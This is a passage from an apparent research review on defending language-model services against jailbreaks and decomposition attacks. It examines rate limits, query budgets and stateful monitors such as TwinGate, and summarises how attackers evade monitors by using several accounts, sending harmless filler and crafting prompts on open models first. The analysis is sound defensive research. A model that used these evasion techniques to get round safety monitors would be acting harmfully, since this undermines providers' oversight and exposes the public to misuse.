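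Other mechanisms cannot entirely avoid the trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much an honest user can learn from any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε. The bound is loose when the user's question is far from every forbidden one, or when the answers would lead an attacker towards harmless conclusions. It is tight when the honest question is close to a forbidden one, as a vaccine researcher's may be. These results would be difficult to apply to a real chatbot because the service would have to know the worst possible leakage over all questions and everything an attacker might already know. The bound also depends on the number of answers that reach one attacker, which the service cannot count if the attacker uses several accounts.

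### Linked requests and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TwinGate, start from this gap between accounts and people. They distinguish linked requests, which the service can attribute to the same user, from an access coalition, which is the person or group who receives a set of answers and can combine them. One person with three unconnected accounts is a single coalition but looks like three users, while an office that shares one login looks like one user even though it may contain several people who never compare answers.

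Suppose three accounts each ask the shop's bot about one hypothetical order. If one person controls all three, that person can work out the discount rule, whereas three separate customers would not learn it. The wording, timing and order of the requests can be identical in both cases, so any rule based only on those details must treat both cases the same way, even though the attack succeeds in only one.

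Sun and colleagues prove that if the service's record is the same with or without pooling, further analysis of that record cannot reveal the pooling. Draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal activations would also be the same, because the service computes them from the same requests. The proof does not cover information from elsewhere, such as identity checks or evidence of how someone used an answer. It also does not show that pooling is always undetectable, since careless attackers may expose themselves by reusing an account or sending all their requests within a minute.

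The analysis uses an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power to find the best that any monitor could do. This monitor has the complete history of requests and a record of which ones the service can link, and it can look up which part of a forbidden task each request supplies. It cannot tell who will combine the answers. A real monitor with the same information or less cannot do better.

### What blocking costs honest users

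Assume first that the attacker gets one attempt at each part, and that an attack request is equally likely to be any of the matching requests the service receives. In the shop, suppose the attacker asks each of the three questions once, while 20, 50 and 10 honest customers ask the same three. Blocking the third question stops the attack while affecting the fewest honest customers. If the shop always blocks it, every attack fails and ten honest customers get no answer. If the shop instead blocks each of the eleven requests with a probability of 20%, it stops one attack in five and blocks two honest requests on average.

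In general, let *D* be the number of honest requests for the scarcest part of each task, added up over all tasks, and let *B* be the average number of honest requests that the service blocks. The lowest achievable attack success rate on the least protected task is

max{0, 1 − *B*/*D*}.

With *D* = 10 and *B* = 2 it is 80%, as in the shop. In Sun and colleagues' data, *D* is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of these requests, and a service willing to block 1% could reduce attack success only to about 94%.

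With retries, the ideal monitor has to block every attempt at the part it chooses. Honest users who meet a refusal also try again, so each one it turns away uses up several blocked requests. If everyone tries up to *R* times and the service blocks a share β of all matched benign requests, including retries, the lowest achievable attack success rate becomes

max{0, 1 − β/(*d*[*R* − (*R* − 1)β])}.

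Here *d* is the share of honest jobs that the service would have to turn away completely to stop every attack. A job is one user's need for one answer, however many attempts it takes. The table uses *d* = 0.0506, one of the values in the paper, and assumes that the service blocks 1% of matched benign requests.

| Attempts allowed | Lowest attack success rate | Honest jobs blocked completely |
|---|---|---|
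| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 0.20% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

Part of the increase arises because the formula limits blocked requests rather than failed jobs. With five attempts, blocking 1% of requests makes only 0.2% of honest jobs fail completely, so the service also does less harm to honest users. Sun and colleagues give a second formula for a service that limits the share *f* of honest jobs that fail completely. The lowest attack success rate is then max{0, 1 − *f*/*d*}, which does not depend on the number of attempts. At *f* = 1% it stays at 80.2%, so retries alone do not defeat the ideal monitor. With five attempts, however, the service would refuse about 4.8% of honest requests, because it would have to refuse the same honest people repeatedly.

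A service can stop attacks while blocking far fewer honest requests if it can recognise honest users. Suppose most people who legitimately ask for a part are regular customers with established accounts, while the attacker uses new ones. The service can block the first request from any unfamiliar account and let the regulars through. Sun and colleagues calculate that, with one attempt, this would stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of matched benign requests, compared with 17.5% if every honest job also came from a new account. But the advantage shrinks quickly when the attacker can retry. If the service can block 1% of requests, attack success rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

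### Testing real monitors

Real monitors also have to recognise what a request is for. Sun and colleagues tested them on 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that two commercial models refuse as a whole but that can be split into permitted parts, 365 in total. They matched these parts with 11,393 benign requests, and automated tests confirmed that the answers to those requests supplied the same functions. They used a large set of ordinary chat requests as background traffic.

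The researchers chose each monitor's threshold on one group of tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of background requests. They then tested it on others. The table gives results for one attempt per part, first on 21 tasks from the main collection and then on 23 tasks of unfamiliar kinds.

| Policy | Attack success, main tasks | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Matched benign requests blocked |
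|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
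| Record of the functions requested | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching with known parts of tasks | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of every part, all users combined | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within both caps reduced attack success below 97.6%. The policy in the sixth row reduced it to 2.5% by blocking almost two-thirds of legitimate requests. Badly chosen thresholds were only part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues chose new thresholds directly on the unfamiliar tasks, which a real service could not do in advance, the lowest attack success within the 1% cap was still 96.3%.

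Five of the monitors' eight scoring methods distinguished requests for parts of the forbidden tasks from background traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But the monitors could not distinguish an attacker's request from an honest one for the same function. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, they typically blocked attack requests only about 3% more often than matched benign ones.

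Some methods at first seemed to distinguish attack requests from matched benign ones almost perfectly, but only because every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters and none of the original attack requests did. When the researchers removed the shared text, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. In the main tests, they had already guarded against such clues by rotating which of the matched requests they treated as the attacker's.

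The last row of the table shows a reference policy that no real service could run, because it requires knowing exactly which part each request supplies. When it added up the requests of all users, it stopped every attack, but it also treated unrelated users as if they were working together and blocked more than a fifth of matched benign requests. When it added up each account's requests separately, it blocked no honest user, but an attacker who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

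Retries weakened the defences that had seemed to work the most. One test was meant to confirm that the data could reveal a good defence at all. In that test, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 8.75% on average and the method that matches known parts held it to zero, both within the caps. Attack success against each rose to almost 99% with one retry per part and to 100% with five attempts.

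Sun and colleagues adapted the public version of TwinGate, which read only the first 64 tokens of each request, though a typical request in this test had more than a thousand. After they let it read more and corrected its search, it recognised relevant requests moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. But it gave nearly all of them almost the same high similarity score, so no threshold within the caps blocked anything. The test shows that this adaptation fails on long programming requests when many legitimate requests look similar, but not that TwinGate fails in general.

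### How far the assumptions hold

The success rates apply only to tasks that can be decomposed. Of 491 candidate tasks, 229 dropped out because the separate answers did not work or did not fit together, even with no monitor blocking them. An attacker who picked a task without knowing whether it could be decomposed would have a success rate well below 100%. All the tasks were synthetic programming exercises, whose parts are easy to specify and check. A biological project may depend on laboratory skill that no set of answers supplies.

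The researchers also constructed the benign traffic. They kept only tasks in which every part had at least ten matched benign requests, which left 91 tasks and ensured that blocking any part would also refuse legitimate requests. If almost nobody legitimately asks for some necessary part, *D* is small and the service can refuse that part with little effect on honest users. In a version of the test with about one matched benign request for every attack request, the running-summary monitor held attack success to 40% with one attempt and 84% with five. Nobody outside the providers knows how often honest users ask for the parts of real forbidden tasks, and the rate probably varies a lot by subject.

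A provider may also judge a policy by the share of all benign requests it blocks. In one of the paper's traffic mixtures, only 0.061% of benign requests matched part of a forbidden task. The reference policy that stopped every attack would have blocked about 0.016% of all benign requests, which many services might accept. But about a quarter of the matching requests would still go unanswered, and most of the people making them would be security engineers doing their jobs.

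The most important assumption for a rate limit is that new identities are free. Sun and colleagues counted how many identities each attack used but did not put a price on them. Their attackers could send every request from a different account, and the service could not link these accounts to each other.

### What a rate limit adds

A rate limit doesn't reveal who is pooling answers, so on its own it cannot improve the choice of which requests to block. It can restrict the number of attempts and, if accounts are costly, make an attacker pay to continue. Sun and colleagues list rate limits, payment and reliable identity checks among the measures their result might not apply to. They conclude that effective protection needs either independent evidence linking requests or costly identities and retries.

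How much this helps depends on the form of attack. For repeated attempts, suppose the service flags every failure and permanently blocks an account at its fifth flag. Each account then provides five attempts, and an attacker needs on average

1/(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)

accounts. This is about 20 accounts if each attempt has a 1% chance, 4.4 if it has a 5% chance, and barely more than one if it has a 50% chance. The limit therefore multiplies the protection of a model that already refuses reliably and adds little to one that does not.

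A limit on flags per account can also force an attacker to use more accounts to learn. Before the main retry tests on unfamiliar tasks, the attacker in the experiment had observed 2,048 decisions to allow or block a request. If a tenth of those had been flagged refusals, the attacker would have needed about 40 accounts under a limit of five flags per account. But in those tests, the learned approach hardly improved on using a new account for each request, so making learning harder would not have helped much.

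Decomposition is much harder to make expensive. With no defence in place, an attack on the unfamiliar tasks took an average of 3.45 requests. Even if the service flagged every request, most such attacks could finish on a single account before its fifth flag. A monitor that adds up the parts each account requests could stop that, but an attacker could evade it by dividing the parts between at least two accounts, which would cost a few dollars if an account does.

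## Experiments on how many queries gradual attacks need

How much a rate limit helps depends on how many queries an attack needs. Published success rates often don't show this number, even though one method may have been allowed a single query per task and another several hundred. Several studies from the second half of 2026 give attacks a fixed number of queries or score later successes lower.

### Success within a shared budget

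He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, retested eleven published attacks. Three use fixed templates, one tries random variations of a request, and seven have a language model write the attempts. Each attack could send at most *B* queries per forbidden request and stopped at its first success. If *s*ᵢ(*B*) is 1 when the attack on request *i* succeeds within *B* queries and 0 when it does not, the attack success rate over *n* requests is

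ASR@*B* = (1/*n*) ∑ᵢ *s*ᵢ(*B*).

Refusals and blocked responses count as queries, but calls to the attacker's own helper models do not. Excluding those calls suits the study of rate limits because the service never receives them.

The table shows average results on 100 forbidden requests for five target models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Best-of-N tries random variations, while the other methods use a language model.

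| Attack | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the query budget. Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR came last with one query, third with five and sixth with a hundred. TAP did better than Best-of-N with five queries but worse with a hundred. When He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the models, the curves kept their general shape, but small gaps between attacks at a single budget could be due to chance.

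If a service flags every failure and blocks an account at its fifth flag, as assumed earlier, the five-query column shows how many requests an attacker could complete by using a new account for each one. With five queries instead of a hundred, Best-of-N would succeed on about two-thirds fewer requests and ReNeLLM on about a sixth fewer. A short attack doesn't need automation, since one set of eight fixed templates succeeded on 91.2% of the requests with at most eight queries each.

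Attackers can also send fewer queries to the service by doing more work on their own machines. To reach 60% success on the smaller Llama model, PAIR needed a budget of 13 queries and an average of about 7 calls to the attacker's own model. ReNeLLM needed only one query but more than 17 such calls. A rate limit gives attackers more reason to make this trade, because it restricts only queries to the service.

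The published attacks succeeded less often on newer models. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReNeLLM succeeded on an average of 14.7% of requests within five queries and 35.3% within twenty. Best-of-N succeeded on 1.7% and 7.0%. He and colleagues designed their own attack, ReCode, to need few queries. It succeeded on 46.0% of requests within five queries, 59.7% within ten and 70.3% within twenty. On GPT-5 alone, it succeeded on 85% within twenty queries and used about seven on average.

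The percentages depend on which model judges the answers. Llama Guard 4, a classifier, judged the first set of tests. GPT-4o judged the second, in which only the highest score counted as a success. TAP reached 31% on the larger gpt-oss model in both sets, although it had a hundred queries in the first and twenty in the second. The two judges probably had different thresholds for success, so how the success rate grows with the query budget is more informative than any single percentage.

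### Repeating a request and varying it

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks with fixed budgets of 5, 15, 36 or 80 queries, depending on the type of attack. For comparison, they sent each forbidden request repeatedly without disguise. On Vicuna, an older open model, this succeeded for 58% of requests within five queries and 98% within eighty. The success rate rose only from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.

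Eighty queries succeeded on 11% of requests to GPT-4o, far below the 69% expected if every batch of five had an independent 7% chance of success. This suggests that the model refuses the same requests nearly every time, however often they are repeated. A limit on unchanged retries adds little protection there. Disguising requests worked far better than repeating them. Within 36 queries, the best disguise succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for plain repetition.

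A cap on attempts can help more when the attacker varies them and the model usually refuses. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to check the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before each answer. They then attacked the original and trained versions with AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method that puts each attempt in a single message.

| Target | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
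|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Allowing three attempts instead of ten would prevent about a quarter of the successes against the original Llama model, but more than two-thirds of those against the trained one. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that capping attempts protects stronger models much more than weaker ones. Both results fit the earlier calculation for repeated attempts.

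### Putting a cost on each query

A success rate at one budget treats the first query and the last as equally good. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that falls as an attack uses more queries. For request *i*, let *S*ᵢ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K*ᵢ the number of queries after the first, and *N* the maximum number of such queries. The score is

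*Z*ᵢ = max{0, *S*ᵢ − *c*(*K*ᵢ/*N*)²},

averaged over all requests. With their setting of *c* = 0.2, an immediate success scores 1 and a success on the last permitted query scores 0.8.

They applied the score to three attacks on three open models of about seven billion parameters each. GCG, which had up to 250 steps, had a plain success rate of 54% on Vicuna but a score of 45.3%. PAIR, which had 20 steps, had a plain success rate of 60% on Zephyr but a score of 48%. The third attack, PAP, uses one query, so its score equalled its plain success rate.

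PAIR's score was exactly one-fifth below its success rate on all three models, so every success received the full discount. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR ran through all twenty steps in their experiment, so its score doesn't measure how early it could have succeeded. The GCG results also have little to do with rate limits, because GCG relies on the target model's internal calculations and an attacker can't run it through the ordinary interface of a closed service.

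The score also depends on the maximum number of queries chosen for each attack. A success on the twentieth query loses a fifth of its value if the maximum is 20, but only about 0.1% if it is 250, although a service that blocks accounts after a fixed number of flags would treat both cases the same. The score also falls gradually as queries increase, whereas a block stops an attack outright. An attack that always succeeds on its last permitted query scores 80%, the same as one that succeeds immediately on 80% of requests and fails on the rest. If the last query is the 250th, a limit might stop the first attack completely and hardly affect the second. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the score alongside the plain success rate, and they leave the effectiveness of detection for later work.

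Miah and colleagues instead calculate the cost of each successful jailbreak:

*ĉ* = *b̄*/ASR,

where *b̄* is the average effort per forbidden request, including requests on which the attack fails. If an attack spends an average of ten messages on each request and succeeds on one in five, each success costs fifty messages. Dividing the cost against a defended model by the cost against the original model gives a multiplier.

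The experiments covered seven multi-turn attacks on 120 forbidden requests. The training reduced the attacks' average success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. The effort multiplier ranged from 3.1 for AMA to 121.9 for ICON. Effort is counted in turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or search rounds for others, so the multipliers do not translate directly into numbers of queries.

Most of the increase comes from attacks failing more often, rather than from successful attacks taking longer. Success for Crescendo, an escalation attack, fell from 74.2% to 14.2%, which accounts for its multiplier of 5.2, since the average effort per request hardly changed. ICON succeeded on two of the 120 requests to the trained model, so one more success would have cut its multiplier from about 122 to about 81. ICON also stopped after six attempts whether or not it had succeeded, so an attacker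 who needs one particular answer can't count on getting it by doing 122 times as much work.

The budgets still indicate roughly how long escalation takes. Against the original Llama model, X-Teaming succeeded on 90.8% of requests with three conversations of at most seven turns each. Crescendo had three conversations of up to ten turns. These attacks take more messages than the quickest single-message ones, but a person could send all the messages in an afternoon.

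### Total queries and flagged queries

All these budgets count every query, but a topic-specific limit counts only flagged ones. If a fraction *f* of an attacker's queries is flagged, the account reaches a threshold of *T* flags after an average of *T*/*f* queries. With a threshold of five, the account reaches the limit after five queries if the service flags every one, and after an average of fifty if it flags one in ten.

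He et al. provide one of the few measurements of both numbers. When they attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6, the interface marked some queries as blocked by a content filter. They compared ReCode with two simplified versions, each missing one component. The last column gives the number of filtered queries per success.

| Version of the attack | Success within 20 queries | Queries for 100 requests | Share filtered | Filtered queries per success |
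|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46% | 1,580 | 40.4% | 13.9 |
| First simplified version | 38% | 1,527 | 29.3% | 11.8 |
| Second simplified version | 57% | 1,198 | 15.1% | 3.2 |

The second simplified version needed about 40% fewer queries per success than the complete attack, and 77% fewer filtered queries. At four filtered queries a week, the complete attack would take about three and a half weeks per success and the simplified one less than a week. Counting only total queries would miss most of this difference.

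The filter marks are an imperfect substitute for a provider's own count of flags. A provider may also record suspicious queries that it does not block, which would make its count higher. The flags may also be concentrated in requests that the attack never completed, in which case the successful requests had fewer flags than the average suggests.

For escalation, Miah and colleagues report that the share of turns in which their trained model detected a sign of manipulation rose from 4% at the first turn of an attack to 85% by the seventh. If the share rose evenly and each detection counted as a flag, a seven-turn conversation would raise about three flags, too few to reach a threshold of five. Three such conversations would raise about nine, so a count that continued across conversations would catch an attacker who had to start again. The detection rate was close to zero in harmless conversations,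 but these were not benign requests matched to the attacks, so the rate is weak evidence of how many flags a microbiologist would collect.

Nearly all the experiments ran without account enforcement, so they measure how many queries an attack needs, not how a limit affects it. He et al. give rate limits and account suspensions as reasons for counting queries, but in their tests a flagged query used up only one unit of the attacker's budget, and the attacker never had to wait a week or find a new identity.

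Enforcing a limit could change the results in either direction. A block might interrupt an attack just before it succeeded, or persuade the attacker to give up. But an attacker who expected a limit could choose the method that drew the fewest flags, and none of the main comparisons rewarded attacks for avoiding flags. Researchers could test this by ending each attack at its fifth flag and reporting success after a fixed number of flags as well as after a fixed number of queries.

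### Short attacks and long searches

A rate limit barely affects an attack that succeeds within about a dozen queries, at least if the attacker needs only one answer. ReNeLLM succeeded within that range on the older models, and ReCode did on more than half of the requests to the newer ones. Many decomposition attacks also stay within that range, since Brown and colleagues allowed theirs only twelve calls per task.

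An attacker who needs many answers is easier to slow down, because a service adds up an account's flags across all its requests. The experiments gave each forbidden request its own budget. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example needs sixty answers, which would take about 500 queries at ReCode's average on GPT-5. Nearly 450 of those would fail. If the service flagged every failure, an attacker who raised four flags a week on a single account would need more than two years. If it flagged only 15% of the queries, the attack would take about 19 weeks. Both figures assume that the attacker starts afresh for each answer. Reusing a successful approach would reduce the number of queries, but the experiments did not measure by how much.

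Attacks such as Best-of-N fall between these cases. Best-of-N's success rate on the older models doubled between ten and a hundred queries, so a limit of ten queries would prevent about half of the successes it would have with a hundred.

Rate limits can help most against automated searches that need thousands of queries or more. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used accounts exempt from bans and needed about 660,000 queries ($330) to defeat one deployed classifier and about 800,000 ($210) to defeat another. They recommend monitoring across many requests. Even if a service flagged only 1% of the 660,000 queries, it could block 1,320 accounts at five flags each. The attacker would then probably spend more on accounts than on queries.

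A service can count only the queries it receives, and some attackers develop their prompts on openly available models and send the service only the finished ones. Luo and Han tested five methods of this kind with 15 queries per request. On GPT-4o, the methods succeeded on 8% to 16% of requests, compared with 7% for plain repetition. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of them did no better than plain repetition, which succeeded on 5%, but the fifth reached 44%. Prompts developed this way often fail on a different model, but when they work, the service may receive only a handful of queries from an attack that took thousands of steps elsewhere.

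## Experiments on monitors that remember a user's past requests

A count of five flags on an account is the same whether they came from five wordings of a forbidden question, five steps of one project or five unrelated misunderstandings. A stateful monitor may be able to distinguish these cases because it keeps some of the earlier requests and evaluates each new one together with them. It can also flag a request that looks harmless by itself but is part of a harmful task split into pieces.

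### The precedent from image classifiers

Early stateful monitors protected image classifiers from attackers who change a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Without access to the classifier's internal calculations, an attacker has to find the right change by trial and error, usually by sending many near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) argued that remembering past queries gives the defender a new advantage against this search.

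*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies their method to a related attack, explains that the detector works on groups of *k* + 1 similar queries, so it can raise at most one alarm per group. If *k* is 49, a search of 1,000 queries raises at most 20 alarms, which would still be more than enough for a service that closes accounts after five alarms.

Attackers who knew about the defence found ways around it. In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues concluded that stateful defences were not yet secure against such searches. According to Brown and colleagues, the adaptive attack from that work also defeats a later defence that adjusts its own thresholds.

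The method relies on the attacker's queries resembling one another. Rewordings of one forbidden question usually do, but if the attacker splits a task into parts, the requests may have no words in common. A monitor for a language model therefore has to detect that requests serve the same purpose, which is harder than finding near-copies of a picture.

### Remembering one account's requests

Brown and colleagues designed their biology test around attackers who need a strong model's help. They started from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 write harder and more harmful questions. They kept a question only if several capable models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and weaker open models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions.

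The table gives the share of questions answered correctly within twelve calls to the target model. The jailbreak column shows the best of four methods, and the last column shows decomposition with a small model that the researchers trained to split questions well.

| Target model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
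| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. But the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped, because a refusal scores zero while random guessing among four options scores about 25%. The small attacking model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions and answered the parts itself, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 percentage points.

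The gain also depends on which model the attacker already has. The open model Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Llama-3.1-405B, which refused some of the questions when asked directly, rose from 34% to 71% with that help. A limit on GPT-5 would therefore not have lowered the score of an attacker using Qwen3-235B on this test.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a service could catch these attackers if it could link all of a user's requests. In their simplest monitor, a judge model reads as many of the account's most recent requests as fit into its context. They assume a realistic judge has room for about 30. This rolling window works well when half of the requests belong to an attack. But if the attacker sends enough harmless requests in between, the earlier fragments drop out of the window before the judge can connect them with later ones.

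The improved monitor scores every request with a classifier and stores each account's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. The judge reads this list and labels the user as harmful or benign. The service then refuses all further requests from users labelled harmful.

When Llama-3-70B judged users by their buffers instead of judging single requests, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so it would rank about 14 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of 29. The AUC of the smaller Llama-Guard-3-8B, which the researchers had trained on the same kind of attack, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The smaller model was better at judging single requests, so the larger one seems to have gained from its ability to reason about several requests together.

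Harmless filler can also push fragments out of the buffer, because the classifier sometimes rates a harmless request as more suspicious than a fragment. An AUC of 0.76 for single requests means this happens in 24% of comparisons. If an account sends 400 requests and four belong to an attack, an average fragment ranks below about 95 harmless requests, more than enough to fill the buffer's 30 places. The harmless requests in that measurement were also about hazardous subjects, so everyday questions would displace fewer fragments.

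Brown and colleagues found that filler caused more false alarms with every classifier they tried, but the buffer performed much better than checking requests one at a time. The table gives the share of flags that were correct when each method caught 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of requests that were harmful | Single requests | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
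| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Even with the buffer, more than four-fifths of the flags were false. The proportion would be higher in a service where attackers are rarer than in the test, so it would not be safe to let this judge close accounts by itself.

The experiment did not account for the time an attacker needs to send filler requests. If one request in 400 belongs to the attack, twelve useful calls require 4,800 requests. Sending them takes four hours under a general limit of 20 requests a minute, or four months at 40 requests a day, the rate of the typical user in the earlier example. A general rate limit does little against a short attack, but it is more useful when a monitor forces the attacker to send thousands of harmless requests to avoid detection.

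### Monitoring a conversation

A service that cannot link a visitor's sessions can still keep a record of the current conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap monitor that uses this record. Each time a request arrives, a language model reads all the requests so far and estimates whether they serve a harmful goal.

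Researchers at Oxford reran nine versions of this monitor for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They used 582 conversations in which a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless conversations. An AI agent carried out the requests step by step. With a limit of 10% on falsely flagged conversations, the simplest version caught 94.4% of the attacks.

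Under the same limit, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the benchmark's attacks, while one that also had the whole conversation as context caught 94.3%.

The timing of the flags was much worse. The researchers marked the stretch of each harmful conversation from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the task. The simplest version raised its first flag within this stretch in only 13.6% of the attacks, and the best monitor did so in about half. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Of the 21 that the researchers inspected, many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, but it may be a response to behaviour that also occurs in honest work.

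A false-positive rate of 10% per conversation is high for a service that locks users out after a set number of flags. If a typical user's 280 weekly requests form 35 conversations, the monitor would wrongly flag an average of 3.5 conversations a week. A limit of five flags in seven days would then lock out about 27% of such users every week.

With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step. The benchmark treats these flags as errors because no harm followed. They would often be useful for a topic-specific limit, which needs to count refused attempts. A provider therefore has to decide whether a flag should mean that a user tried to get forbidden help or was about to receive it.

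TurnGate, from the 2026 paper *One Turn Too Late*, follows the stricter meaning. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes it as a single trained monitor that reads the conversation and the answer the model is about to give, then blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm. Checking the draft answer can help when a vague question would draw a dangerously specific reply. But a new conversation starts with an empty history unless the service links it to the old one.

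### Connecting requests without identities

TwinGate, published in April 2026, assumes that the service has no information about who sent a request, so Sun and colleagues treat all traffic as one stream and connect requests only by their content. They trained an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, on fragments of thousands of forbidden tasks. The training moved fragments of the same task close together and pushed ordinary requests away from them, so two fragments of a task can end up close even if they share no words.

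Let *z*ₜ be the list of numbers for a new request and *z*ⱼ the list for an earlier one. Their product *z*ₜ · *z*ⱼ is larger the closer they are. TwinGate blocks the new request if

max*ⱼ* (*z*ₜ · *z*ⱼ) > τ,

which means that at least one earlier request is closer than the threshold τ allows.

This rule alone would block many people who ask the same harmless question. TwinGate therefore uses another encoder, which Sun and colleagues did not train for this task, to find requests with nearly the same literal meaning. If a new request closely matches an earlier one, TwinGate copies the earlier decision and skips the test for shared purpose. Copying keeps decisions consistent, but it repeats any mistake for everyone who later asks nearly the same question.

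The first fragment of an attack gets through because the monitor has no earlier requests to match it against. Sun and colleagues tested how much evidence the monitor should require before flagging later fragments, a choice similar to setting the threshold on a query counter. They kept false positives below 0.2% of harmless requests in every test.

| Close matches required | Attacks caught | Average position of the first blocked request |
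|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match, an attacker typically receives one or two answers before the first block. In the main evaluation, TwinGate caught more than 76% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. But an attack counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any of its fragments, and the attacker could still try to reword or omit that fragment. TwinGate has no accounts to restrict, so it can't stop an attacker from sending more requests after a block.

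Sun and colleagues addressed this with live attacks by CKA-Agent, an automated method that splits a task into parts and keeps searching for ones the model will answer. Its success rate was about 99% without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. It rose to 16% when another model reworded every fragment, and to 18% when the attacker used a complete copy of TwinGate to optimise each request. More attempts hardly increased these rates. Sun and colleagues explain that TwinGate also stores the failed attempts, which makes later fragments of the same task easier to recognise. Repeated attempts therefore help detection, as they do with a flag counter, even though TwinGate does not identify them as coming from one person.

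The same researchers tested whether an attacker could get honest users blocked by filling TwinGate's memory with misleading requests. Even an attacker who knew in advance what those users would ask could not noticeably raise the false-positive rate.

The results depend on how closely new attacks and new customers resemble the data. Performance fell slightly when the researchers reserved one of the three models that split the tasks for testing, but a closely related model remained in the training set. Most of the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, so the 0.2% false positive rate is weak evidence of how the monitor would treat a security engineer who legitimately needs the same function as an attacker. In the August 2026 retest on such matched requests, an adapted version of TwinGate blocked nothing when kept within the false positive limit.

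On four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.3 seconds. A version of Yueh-Han's monitor handled less than a tenth as many, took close to a second and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison put Yueh-Han's monitor at a disadvantage because the original design follows one user, while the tested version used a window over an anonymous stream, which contains mostly other people's requests.

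Memory limits TwinGate more than speed does. One processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million past requests, and delays rose sharply at seven million. At 1,000 requests a second, six million requests arrive in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues could merge similar old requests and keep a quarter as many entries with little loss of detection, which would extend the history to almost seven hours. Catching someone who sends one fragment a day would take far more memory. A flag counter can cover months because it stores only a few timestamps per account.

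### Collecting evidence across accounts

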